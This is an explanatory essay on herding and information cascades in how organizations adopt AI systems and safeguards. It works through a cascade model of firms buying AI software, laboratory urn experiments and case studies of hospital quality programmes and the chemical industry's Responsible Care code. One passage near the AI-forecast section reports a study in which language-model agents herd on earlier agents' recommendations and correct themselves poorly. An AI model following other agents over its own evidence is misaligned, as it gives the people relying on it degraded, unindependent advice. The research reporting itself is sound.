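# Herding and information cascades in how organizations adopt AI systems and safeguards

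## Why organizations copy one another and what copying reveals

Organizations that buy AI systems, or write rules for using them safely, often look first at what similar organizations have done. This can lead to herding, in which many organizations make the same choice after seeing others make it. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI product for reading scans, and the vendor says that forty other hospitals already use it. The hospital can't tell from that number how many of the forty tested the product on their own patients before signing. If all forty tested it independently, their adoption is better evidence than the hospital could produce alone. If two tested it and the other thirty-eight followed them, the evidence amounts to two tests. It is also possible that none of the forty tested it.

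What an adoption reveals about quality or safety depends on why the organization copied its peers. The peers may know something it doesn't, or a manager may fear being wrong alone. Making the same choice as others may also bring compatibility or legitimacy, or a law or funder may require it.

### Information

Copying is often sensible. An earlier buyer may have evidence that others cannot see (a private signal), such as the results of its own trial, and its purchase reveals some of that evidence. But a choice conveys evidence poorly. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) cite transplant patients who refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused. A refusal may reflect a defect in the organ or only an earlier patient's refusal.

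When newcomers can see all the earlier signals, the shared evidence keeps growing and people eventually settle on the right choice, but when they see only what others chose, learning can stall early. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives the example of a hundred investors considering an emerging market. Twenty think it worth entering and eighty do not, so they would stay out if they pooled their views. Suppose instead that they decide at different times, without pooling their views, and that the first few to buy come from the twenty. Several of the eighty then take those purchases as good news and buy too, which persuades more of them. Most of the hundred can end up in an investment that most had privately judged bad.

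In the extreme case, an information cascade, each chooser rationally follows earlier choices regardless of its own private signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues call an action inside a cascade "uninformative to later agents". The hospital with forty peers would therefore learn a good deal from an early buyer that acted on its own trial, but nothing from a late buyer that followed the others.

### Reputation

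The manager who signs a contract for an organization also has a career to consider. In reputational herding, managers copy others because being wrong alone would hurt their reputations more than being wrong with others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how managers could rationally protect their standing in the labour market by ignoring substantive private information and mimicking one another, even though this harms society.

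In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each is either able or not, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. An able manager receives a signal that carries information about the return, while the other kind receives only noise. Two able managers tend to receive the same signal because both signals reflect the actual return. Afterwards, the employers observe both decisions and the outcome, and revise their opinion of each manager.

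An example with invented numbers shows why a manager whose evidence contradicts her predecessor's choice protects her reputation better by copying that choice. Suppose half of all managers are able, and good and bad investments are equally common. An able manager's signal about an investment is right 80% of the time, a poor manager's is right 50% of the time, and two able managers always receive the same signal. Employers initially assume that both managers act on their own signals, and they judge ability using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If both managers chose wrongly, the probability that the second is able falls only from 50% to 46%, but if she alone chose wrongly, it falls to 13%. If both chose rightly, it rises to 65%, compared with 53% if she alone did.

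Employers who understand that the second manager is copying the first learn nothing from her choice, so her reputation stays at 50%. Conformity "preserves the fog", as Bikhchandani and Sharma put it, and gives the first manager some cover too. In a longer queue, every manager copies the first, who may have been acting on noise, so forty such adoptions reflect at most one private signal.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, found that managers who care about their reputations can herd even when their signals are independent. Scharfstein and Stein had thought that such herding required able managers to make correlated mistakes, but the model needs that correlation only at one particular starting belief about how likely the investment is to succeed. At other starting beliefs, the second manager can herd because she wants to look well informed, so she backs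 whichever outcome seems likelier after seeing her predecessor's choice. Ottaviani and Sørensen also showed that a manager may copy where an owner would not. If the two signals cancel out and the investment loses money on average, an owner with the same evidence would not invest, but a manager guarding a reputation might.

Some evidence suggests that real professionals behave this way. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, published in *Strategy Science*, compares stock analysts who won awards with runners-up of similar ability. The results fit a model in which people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a mistake. A buyer might therefore give more weight to an adopter secure enough to have said no. Generalizing from analysts to hospitals is a big leap, though, because an analyst's forecast can soon be checked against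 events, while a software purchase may never be evaluated.

### Network benefits

A network benefit is a gain, such as compatibility, that comes from making the same choice as others, regardless of the quality of that choice. For example, if a company's suppliers all use one technical standard for connecting AI agents to their ordering systems, the company gains by adopting it too, even if a rival standard protects better against intruders.

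Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that effects of this sort can make behaviour converge without anybody learning anything. Bikhchandani and Sharma mention bank runs as a case where such effects are strong. A depositor who sees others withdrawing their money may be right to withdraw too, even if the bank was sound that morning, because the withdrawals can make the bank fail.

Wide use is a good reason to adopt a shared standard because it helps with compatibility, but it is no evidence that the standard is secure. A buyer who correctly hears that "everyone is on it" can mistake this for evidence of safety.

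### Legitimacy and requirement

*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts how the sociologist Walter Powell, newly hired at Yale in 1979, watched brightly dressed students go into the bathrooms before interviews with consulting firms and come out in white shirts and navy jackets. Powell and his fellow sociologist Paul DiMaggio wanted to know why organizations in the same field grow alike. They called this tendency institutional isomorphism, and *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) traced it to three pressures.

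Coercive pressure comes from law, politics and funders. For example, a foundation may fund a government reform project on condition that the agency uses AI. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when they are uncertain, as when a firm buys generative AI because its competitors have, even though it cannot tell whether the purchase will pay for itself. Normative pressure comes from the professions. For instance, compliance officers who took the same courses may write much the same AI policy for different employers.

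These pressures often occur together. New York's public television station, WNET, depended on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, so it had good reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then recommended a top-down structure, and the station came to resemble other broadcasters. Mimetic pressure also overlaps with the motives economists describe. A firm that copies others under uncertainty may be drawing a reasonable inference from what they know, or its managers may be protecting themselves.

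When an organization adopts a system or safeguard under coercive pressure, its adoption shows that someone required it. The useful question is then whether the regulator or funder tested anything before imposing the requirement. If it did, forty compliant organizations still count as only one test. Under normative pressure, the equivalent question is what the profession's teaching is based on, which is sometimes good evidence.

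AI products may also make organizations more alike from within. Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, observe that many of these tools learn from data pooled across all their users and then recommend what suits the average user. In their example of predictive text, someone types "I hope" and means to add "you're staying safe", but the software suggests "this finds you well". As people accept such suggestions, their writing becomes more alike. Two firms can thus end up with the same practice even though neither looked at the other and nobody in either firm chose it.

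Organizations that adopt something to gain legitimacy may not actually use it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations gain standing, resources and better odds of survival by taking on approved structures, whether or not the structures work. Because these structures often fit the daily work badly, organizations practice decoupling, which means formally adopting a policy or structure while leaving daily practice unchanged. For example, a company decouples when it announces that a person will review every letter an AI system drafts but gives its staff no more time per letter than before.

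On their account, decoupling thrives where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect and discredit a car more easily than a high school graduate. AI safeguards are often hard to judge too, because a year without incidents may mean that the safeguard worked or that nothing tested it. Johnson makes a similar complaint about AI ethics frameworks and advisory boards in *The Responsible AI Cage*, a newsletter essay. Johnson believes that much of their function is to signal membership among organizations that take AI seriously, but presents this as an impression, without data.

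Meyer and Rowan offered a theory, with hypotheses for others to test, and took no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall. People may give their best efforts when everyone assumes they are acting in good faith. For the hospital with forty peers, however, decoupling removes a second source of evidence. The hospital might have hoped that even careless buyers would learn from using the product, but buyers who leave it idle never see it fail and have nothing to report.

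### Assurance laundering

An assurance is a statement, certificate or report offered as a reason to believe that a system or safeguard works. Buyers need assurances because they cannot test everything themselves. When buyers copy one another, an assurance that nobody has checked can come to look checked because others have accepted it. This process has no settled name, so we call it "assurance laundering" here.

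Suppose a vendor believes after a few encouraging demonstrations that its model catches nine in ten cases. A short-staffed hospital accepts the figure without checking it. A second hospital's committee notes that the first hospital, which it respects, uses the product. An insurer sees two reputable customers and drops a question from its form. By the time the fortieth buyer asks, the vendor can truthfully name thirty-nine hospitals and an insurer, but nobody has measured how many cases the model catches.

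Everyone in the chain may act in good faith, and each statement ("they use it", "the insurer accepts it") may be accurate. This is not fraud, which requires somebody who knows that a claim is false, or does not care whether it is true, and who wants another person to rely on it. Meyer and Rowan described how decent people keep such arrangements going. Inspection implies distrust and lowers morale, so accrediting agencies, boards and government departments tend to take credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent".

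A liar can start a chain that honest people then extend, but catching liars does nothing about chains made up entirely of honest people. A laundered claim may also be true. The model may really catch nine cases in ten, even if the grounds for believing so are flawed.

### Reading a record of adoption

Motives are hard to tell apart from outside, and some apparent herds involve no copying. When interest rates rise and many investors sell shares, they may all be reacting to the same public news. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and warn that separating it from real imitation may be impossible in practice, because a record of trades does not show why anyone traded. Records of who bought an AI system don't show the buyers' reasons either, and most cases mix several motives.

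Four questions help in reading an adoption record. Could later adopters see the earlier adopters' test results, or only their names? What evidence did the first adopters have, and did any of it come from someone other than the seller? Why did the others follow? This is usually the hardest question to answer, and often the best available evidence is what the followers stood to lose by holding out. What, if anything, corrected the choice? That depends partly on why the others followed. A published test can break an information cascade because the followers had little evidence and would have welcomed more. The same test may have little effect on a manager who is afraid to stand alone, or on a company whose suppliers all use the standard that failed.

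## The urn experiment and the model of information cascades

Laboratory experimenters, unlike someone reading an adoption record, can know what private evidence each person held because they hand it out themselves. Anderson and Holt (1997) did this with two urns of balls in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*.

In half of the sessions, two-thirds of the balls in urn A were marked a and the rest b, while urn B had the opposite mix. The experimenters picked an urn at random and kept the choice secret. Six students then took turns privately drawing one ball and announcing a guess about which urn was in use. Later students knew the earlier guesses, and a correct guess earned money. The experiment had 72 students and twelve sessions of fifteen rounds each.

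Suppose the first two students guess A and the third draws a b. If the first two guesses reflect what those students drew, she has evidence of two a balls against her one b, so she should guess A as well. But she would also have guessed A after drawing an a, so the fourth student learns nothing from her guess and faces the same choice she did. In one round out of nine, the first two students will both draw misleading balls, and the other four will then guess the wrong urn too.

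Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses leaned one way. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues later counted the cascades in 45 of the rounds played with these urns, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. A cascade formed and lasted to the sixth student in 64% of those rounds, and one formed and then broke in another 27%. In theory, about 20% of cascades should settle on the wrong urn if students whose evidence is evenly balanced go with their own ball, and 29% if they toss a coin.

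### A model of firms choosing an AI product

The theory behind the experiment comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) also showed, independently, that people who each act sensibly can end up copying others instead of using their own information, and that the group does worse as a result.

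To see how the 1992 model works, suppose firms decide one after another whether to adopt an AI product that processes invoices. The product is either good or bad, and at first the two are equally likely. A firm gains as much from adopting a good product as it loses from adopting a bad one, so it adopts if it thinks the product is more likely good than bad. Each firm runs one private test, which gives the right answer with probability p, and the firms' errors are independent. Firms can see what earlier firms decided but not what their tests found. If a firm finds the evidence exactly balanced, it tosses a coin.

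The first firm has only its own test result, so it adopts if the result is positive and rejects if it is negative. The second firm can therefore infer that result from the first firm's decision. If the first firm adopted and the second firm's test is positive, the second adopts too. If the second firm's test is negative, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Now let p, the probability that a test is right, be 0.7. If the product is good, the first firm adopts with probability 0.7. The second then adopts if its test is positive (0.7), or if its test is negative and the coin comes up "adopt" (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), which gives a total of 0.85. The probability that both adopt is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%.

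| What the first two firms do | Probability if the product is good | Probability if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 59.5% | 19.5% |
| One adopts and one rejects | 21% | 21% |
| Both reject | 19.5% | 59.5% |

Two adoptions are about three times as likely if the product is good as if it is bad. This number, called a likelihood ratio, measures how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another. A single positive test has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and a negative test is equally strong evidence in the other direction. A third firm that has seen two adoptions and then gets a negative test therefore still puts the chance that the product is good at 57%, so it adopts.

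The third firm would have adopted regardless of its own test result, so its decision gives the fourth firm no new evidence. The fourth firm adopts for the same reason, and so does every firm after it. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two firms disagree, their tests must have disagreed too, and the third firm is in the same position as the first. In general, a cascade begins as soon as adopters outnumber rejecters by two, or vice versa.

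A cascade usually begins early. With p at 0.7, there is a 79% chance that one has started after two firms, and fewer than one queue in two thousand gets past the tenth firm without one. The order of the test results can affect whether firms adopt. If the first two results are positive and the next two negative, everyone may adopt, but if the two negative results come first, everyone may reject.

The probability that the queue ends up in a correct cascade follows from the table. The first two firms start one with probability p(p+1)/2. They split with probability p(1−p), and then the next two firms have the same chances as the first two. Adding up all the pairs gives

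p(p+1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

For p = 0.7 this comes to about 75%. A firm that followed only its own test would be right 70% of the time, so a late firm gains only about five percentage points from watching all the firms before it. If eleven firms had pooled their test results and followed the majority, they would have been right about 92% of the time.

### What a hundred adopters are worth

Suppose a hundred firms have adopted the product and none has rejected it. The first two adoptions together have a likelihood ratio of about 3, and the other ninety-eight leave it unchanged. A newcomer that started at even odds should put the chance that the product is good at 75%. A vendor's list of a hundred customers is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one positive test by one firm.

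The exact figure depends on what firms do when the evidence is balanced. If the second firm always followed its own test instead of tossing a coin, two adoptions would mean two positive tests. The likelihood ratio would rise to 5.4, and about 84% of cascades would be correct. The list of a hundred customers would then provide as much evidence as two tests.

Each firm made the best choice for itself given what it could see. But a firm that acts on its own test also gives later firms information, and it has no reason to consider their interests. Economists call this an information externality. In the example, ninety-eight firms ran tests whose results could have helped the others but never reached them.

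### What starts a cascade

A cascade can begin even sooner if the first firm is slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose its test is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and they all know this. The second firm will copy the first even when its own test disagrees, and so will every later firm. Every firm's choice then depends on the first firm's test and is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when the firms were equally well informed. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call such first movers "fashion leaders". A hospital known for its research might be a fashion leader in the choice of a medical AI system, even if its advantage were small.

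Extra public information can also make later firms' choices worse. Suppose a magazine reviews the invoice software before any firm has decided, and its reviews are right 71% of the time. The first firm follows the review even if its own test disagrees, and every later firm does too, so each is right 71% of the time. The first two firms do slightly better than they would have without the review, when they would have been right 70% of the time. The rest do worse, because without the review the third firm would have been right about 74% of the time and later ones up to 75%.

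This happens because better public information leads firms to stop using their private signals earlier, after which their decisions add nothing to what the public knows. In this example, a review would have to be right more than about 75% of the time to improve late adopters' choices. A published test of an AI product can help its first readers and still leave a whole industry worse informed, particularly if the test is only a little better than what buyers could do themselves.

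The cost of testing matters even more. So far every firm has run its test for free, but a serious trial of an AI system takes staff, data and time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people are more likely to follow their predecessors when they have to pay for evidence of their own. In the invoice example, a second firm that copies the first is right 70% of the time. It is also right 70% of the time if it runs its own test and tosses a coin when the results conflict. The test doesn't improve its accuracy, so the firm should skip it if testing costs anything. The third firm can reason the same way. A hundred adoptions would then rest on a single test, and the other ninety-nine firms would have no unpublished results to share.

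### What breaks a cascade

Cascades of this kind are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. A cascade is fragile if one more piece of public evidence could break it, even if that evidence is no better than a single organization's own test. Suppose a hundred firms have adopted a product. Only the first two adoptions conveyed information, so the chance that the product is good is still 75%. If somebody then publishes a negative test that is right 70% of the time, the chance falls to 57%. The next firm will adopt if its own test is positive and reject if it is negative, so its decision will again reveal its test result.

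A correct cascade is just as fragile, so a misleading test can also break a good habit. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasted this fragility with conformity that rests on penalties for deviants or on compatibility. That kind of conformity tends to grow more robust as more people join.

A well-informed latecomer can have the same effect. If a firm arrives late with a test that is right more than about 75% of the time, it will act on a negative result despite all the earlier adoptions. When other firms know how good its test is, its refusal makes them look at their own results again. If the same firm had decided first, it would have started a cascade, so well-informed organizations do more good in this model when they decide late.

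Some courts have junior judges vote first so that they don't defer to their seniors. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some modern courts, including those of the US Navy, do something similar. A company's AI purchasing committee could likewise hear from its junior engineers before its chief technology officer.

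Publishing test results goes further, because it prevents evidence from being lost. When firms can see each other's results, a firm that adopts despite its own negative test still adds that result to the shared evidence, and enough negative results will eventually lead later firms to stop adopting.

Visible outcomes can also help correct a mistaken cascade. If firms wrongly adopt a bad product and later buyers can see how it performs, its failures will give them a reason to reject it. But if everyone has rejected a good product, later buyers have no results to see because nobody is using it.

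The model also depends on the choice being yes or no, which hides how confident a buyer was. If firms instead chose how much to spend, and later firms could see the amounts, a firm with a disappointing test might buy slightly fewer licences, and an observer could infer the result. Cascades generally do not occur when choices respond to such small differences in evidence.

Banerjee's model is an exception. People choose from a continuous range of options, but only one option has any payoff. Some people have no private signal, and the rest cannot tell whether theirs is accurate or pure noise. Since a predecessor may have found the right option and a near miss is worthless, copying that choice exactly is better than adjusting it slightly. This is more like picking one vendor from a long list than making a yes-or-no decision about a single product.

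A cascade can break without any new evidence if people suspect that the world has changed, even when it hasn't. AI products change often, so a system that was good when the first firms tested it may have had several updates since. With p at 0.7, firms go back to their own tests once they see more than about a 21% chance that updates have made the product's quality an even bet again.

Overconfidence can help the group too. A second firm that wrongly believes its test is slightly better than the first firm's will follow its own result instead of tossing a coin. Every later firm can then infer both test results from the two firms' decisions, and the share of correct cascades in the example rises from 75% to 84%.

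### Whether people behave as the model predicts

Anderson and Holt concluded that their students generally used information efficiently and followed others when that was rational. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that the students had reasoned this way. A student who sees two guesses of A and draws an a will guess A under almost any rule, which means that many of the guesses were consistent with either careful reasoning or habit.

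The final exam of a microeconomics class that had covered Bayes' rule included a problem about cascades. Each of 63 students learned what imaginary predecessors had chosen, that these predecessors were rational, and how reliable everyone's private signals were. The students then had to make and explain their own choice. In two of the three versions, the right answer was to go against one's own signal. Only 13 of the 42 students who had these versions did so, and none of the 42 gave the correct reasoning. In the third version, the right answer was to follow one's own signal and break with four predecessors, and 16 of 21 students got it right. The rule "follow your own signal" matched 71% of all answers.

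Huck and Oechssler then went back to Anderson and Holt's data and picked out 79 decisions in which Bayes' rule gave a different answer from counting the signals on each side. The students' choices matched Bayes' rule in 39 of them and their own signal in 52.

Both results are strong evidence that people don't work through the mathematics. They are weaker evidence about behaviour when much is at stake, because the better answer to the exam problems was only slightly more likely to be right, with a 51% chance in one version and 54% in another. A student who relied on her own signal in those versions made only a small error. The exam also gave students no chance to learn from repetition, although Anderson and Holt's students improved little over fifteen rounds.

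*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments on cascades and also found that most people failed to follow others when following would have been the better choice. The average player went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, though anything better than even odds should have been enough.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argued that this overstated the problem. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the players what it was. Using the true values and a largely overlapping collection of about 30,000 decisions, they found that when people should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When people should have trusted their own signal,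 they did so 92% of the time. The bias was real but cost the players little. They earned 87% of what they could have when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have trusted their own signal.

A bias of this size would help in the invoice software example. People who trust their own information a little too much give up some of their earnings but leave better evidence for those after them. A second firm whose test conflicts with the first firm's decision faces even odds, so a buyer like Weizsäcker's average player would follow its own test. The first two decisions would then reveal two test results. If both firms adopted, a third firm with a negative test would see odds of 2.3 to 1 that its test was wrong, and would follow them. The cascade would still begin with the third firm, but it would be right 84% of the time.

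Anderson and Holt had only six students in each sequence, so they had little chance to see what happens to a cascade over time. Goeree and colleagues ran the urn experiment with 20 or 40 people in each sequence and with balls that matched the correct urn either five-ninths or six-ninths of the time. The model implies that nearly every sequence should produce one cascade that lasts to the end, but only 25 of 322 did. People kept breaking away, often after only two or three others had followed the pattern, and new cascades then formed.

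The breaks conveyed information, since in 84% of cases the person who broke a cascade held a ball that contradicted it. To explain this, Goeree and colleagues used a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they expect to lose more by them. Someone whose own ball contradicts the cascade expects to lose less by breaking it, so a break suggests such a ball, and observers can learn from it. In this model, beliefs converge on the truth if the sequence is long enough.

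In practice the correction was slow. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct in about 21% of cases, and in the rest people returned to the same wrong answer. Correct cascades were more durable, and fewer than 6% of those that broke gave way to a wrong one. More accurate signals made cascades much more stable. In one extra session, where each ball drawn had a three-quarters chance of indicating the correct urn, 28 of 30 sequences had a cascade that lasted to the end.

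Firms buying AI may correct themselves less readily than these students. Every student received a ball for free, even deep inside a cascade, and most breaks in a cascade came from students whose ball contradicted it. A firm that skipped its own trial because forty others had already bought the product has no contrary evidence to act on.

### When many buyers consult the same AI

In the 1992 model, the firms' tests are independent of one another. That assumption is less likely to hold if firms ask the same AI system for advice. Suppose ten purchasing managers ask the same chatbot which invoice software to buy, and it gives them all the same recommendation. An observer sees ten firms make the same choice, but they may have based it on only one piece of evidence, even though no manager copied another.

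*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds to the model a shared AI forecast, which some firms see while the rest run their own independent tests. Everyone can see the decisions but not which firms used the AI. The shared forecast makes runs of identical decisions more common, which encourages herding. But rational observers know that a run may reflect a single forecast, so they give it less weight. Which effect is stronger depends on how accurate the forecast is and how many firms use it.

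If the forecast is less accurate than a firm's own test, the AI users are the first to ignore their own evidence and follow the crowd, and the forecast never becomes public. In this case, wrong cascades are more common than in the original model if more than half of the firms use the AI. They can be less common if only a few firms use it, at least when firms toss a coin if the evidence is balanced, because the other firms doubt the run of identical choices and keep using their own tests for longer.

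The outcome is different when the AI's forecast is accurate enough to outweigh a run of earlier choices. If independent tests are right 70% of the time, the forecast must be right more than about 84.5% of the time. An AI user whose forecast contradicts the run will then break away, however long the run is, and so reveal the forecast. Everyone else follows it, so even a hundred adoptions provide no more evidence than that one forecast. The crowd is wrong exactly as often as the AI is, and the number of firms using the AI affects only how soon this happens. With a forecast that is right 90% of the time, the crowd would be wrong 10% of the time, well below the 25% in the original example.

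Between these two cases, a more accurate AI can make a wrong cascade more likely. In Wang's example, a tenth of the firms use the AI and independent tests are right 70% of the time. As the forecast improves, the chance of a wrong cascade mostly falls, but at two points it jumps by three or four percentage points. The forecast then has to improve by another four or five points to bring the chance back down to where it was before the jump. Wang assumes that all AI users receive the same forecast, but real systems may give different answers to differently worded questions.

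The evidence on whether AI systems themselves herd is mixed. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, gave four language models a trading experiment that finance professionals had taken earlier, and found cascades in 0–9% of the models' decisions compared with about 20% of the professionals'. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs after seeing how often earlier agents had recommended each one. These models generally herded more than people had in a similar experiment and corrected themselves less reliably, although the more capable models herded less. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results, since each trading agent received a private signal of known reliability, while the song recommenders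 had only their own judgment of the lyrics to weigh against the counts.

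## Quality programmes in hospitals and a safety code in the chemical industry

Unlike a student who copies a guess in the urn experiment, an organization that copies a management programme may end up with something different from what the first adopters tried, because it can adopt the name and the committees without the rest of the programme. Before the current wave of AI, researchers measured what such adoption achieved with quality programmes in US hospitals and with a safety code that the American chemical industry wrote for itself.

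### Early and late adopters

In the late nineteenth century, many US cities gave municipal jobs to supporters of the party that won the election. Reformers wanted civil service rules under which applicants sat exams and a new mayor could not simply dismiss employees. *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983) traced how these rules spread between 1880 and 1935.

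Cities adopted civil service rules quickly where their state required them and slowly elsewhere. Without a state requirement, a city's characteristics, such as its size and the make-up of its population, at first helped predict whether it would adopt the rules, which suggests that cities were responding to their own problems. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the rules had by then become part of what a proper city was supposed to have.

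*Organizational Innovation and Substandard Performance* describes a similar change among 74 US high-technology firms deciding whether to join consortia that pooled research. Poorly performing firms tended to join early. Stronger and more cautious firms joined later, as consortia became a commonly accepted way to do research. Late adopters are therefore not always the weaker organizations.

Inferring motives from who adopted and when is risky, though. If the early cities had shown that exams produced better clerks, cities of every size would have had good reason to follow, and late adoption would have looked just as indiscriminate. The cities with the greatest need may also have adopted already, leaving a more uniform group of later adopters. Determining whether latecomers are copying a proven practice or a fashionable one requires measuring what they gain from it.

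### Total quality management in hospitals

In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied total quality management, a set of practices that manufacturers had made popular for reducing errors and improving performance. They combined survey answers with archival records for more than 2,700 US hospitals.

The researchers looked at what each hospital's programme contained as well as whether it had one. A hospital conformed if its quality practices closely matched the pattern that other adopters had introduced, and customized if it departed from that pattern. For example, a hospital that kept losing laboratory samples might build its programme around the laboratory and leave out much of the standard list of teams and training courses. Another might adopt the full list because that was what other hospitals' programmes included.

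According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Customization or conformity?*, the results supported the predictions that hospitals adopting later would conform more and that conformity would be associated with greater legitimacy but lower efficiency. Early adopters tailored the practices and became more efficient, while later adopters took the standard form and gained legitimacy.

Westphal and colleagues also expected contact between hospitals to have opposite effects on early and late adopters. Having more alliance partners with programmes would go with less conformity among early adopters and more among late ones. They made the same predictions for hospitals in the same hospital system, and again the evidence fitted. Early adopters may have used their contacts to learn how to adapt the programme, and late adopters to learn what others expected of them.

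These results count against the idea that late adopters were copying a proven method. If they had been, the closest copies should have improved efficiency too. But the hospitals chose when to adopt and what to include, so conformity may not have caused the lower efficiency. For example, weak managers might both copy the standard programme and run their hospital inefficiently.

Staw and Epstein (2000) found the same split between reputation and performance in large companies. Companies associated with popular management techniques, including total quality management, did not perform better economically, but they were more admired and observers rated their management more highly.

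In the cascade model, all the firms are choosing the same product, but organizations on a list of adopters may have adopted different things. The early hospitals in the study adapted their quality programmes to their own needs, so their gains were evidence about those adapted versions. A late hospital that cited those gains to justify the standard version would be relying on evidence about a different programme, even if every figure it quoted was correct.

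### Responsible Care

The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. An accident at one company could therefore harm others that had been careful.

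In October 1989, the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, covering matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

The code required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for the results. For instance, it called for continuing reductions in waste but let each company choose how much to cut. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet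 glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

People who expected the code to work could cite the same pressures that make organizations alike. Members met often, so lagging companies might feel ashamed, pick up new norms or learn better methods. Sceptics expected careless companies to join for protection and then do little. Membership could be what King and Lenox called a "smoke screen", making companies look alike to outsiders. After an accident, a company could cite its membership to argue that it had followed accepted practice.

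### Comparing members with non-members

King and Lenox could test these predictions because the US government had collected reports of toxic emissions from individual factories since 1987. Their data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

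King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a simple total in pounds would have counted arsenic the same as isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They based the weights on the thresholds at which companies had to report an accidental spill. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A facility's score was the gap between its actual emissions and that estimate, measured against the usual spread among similar facilities. A firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities counting for more. A firm improved in relative terms if its score fell from one year to the next.

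Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their branch of the industry, or if they worked in a dirtier branch. Large firms, firms focused on chemicals and firms with well-known names were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which names or brands they recognized.

In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began, by about 0.045 points a year on a scale where one point is roughly the usual spread among similar facilities. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between firms. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This second method relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership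 slowed improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

King and Lenox found that the average yearly rate of reduction in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after the code's launch, but by only about 2 among members. Someone looking only at members could easily have concluded that the code was working, because these emissions fell by nearly half across the industry during the period and a member could truthfully report large reductions.

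### Objections to the comparison

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected their progress. Members started out dirtier, but that doesn't easily explain the result, because dirty firms generally improved faster the following year and King and Lenox adjusted for each firm's starting point. Differences in reporting might matter more. If members reported their emissions more carefully, they would have looked dirtier in 1990 than they were, and might have had fewer easy reductions left to make. King and Lenox acknowledged this possibility, but thought it was unlikely to have much effect on their comparison of each firm with itself.

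The programme may also have led companies that never joined to improve. The code called for members to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary, and its publicity may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss much of the benefit. King and Lenox suggested this as one possible explanation for the faster progress among non-members. However, in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

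The code also covered more than toxic emissions, so members might have become better at preparing for emergencies or protecting workers without emitting less. King and Lenox left accidents for later research, partly because accidents are rare and so provide little information about any one firm.

### What certification changed

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needed sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", people who could investigate a company and had no stake in protecting it. They compared the chemical industry with US nuclear power, which set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police its own safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees had judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could rely on a government regulator with the power to punish. It twice showed the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case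 the regulator ordered a shutdown.

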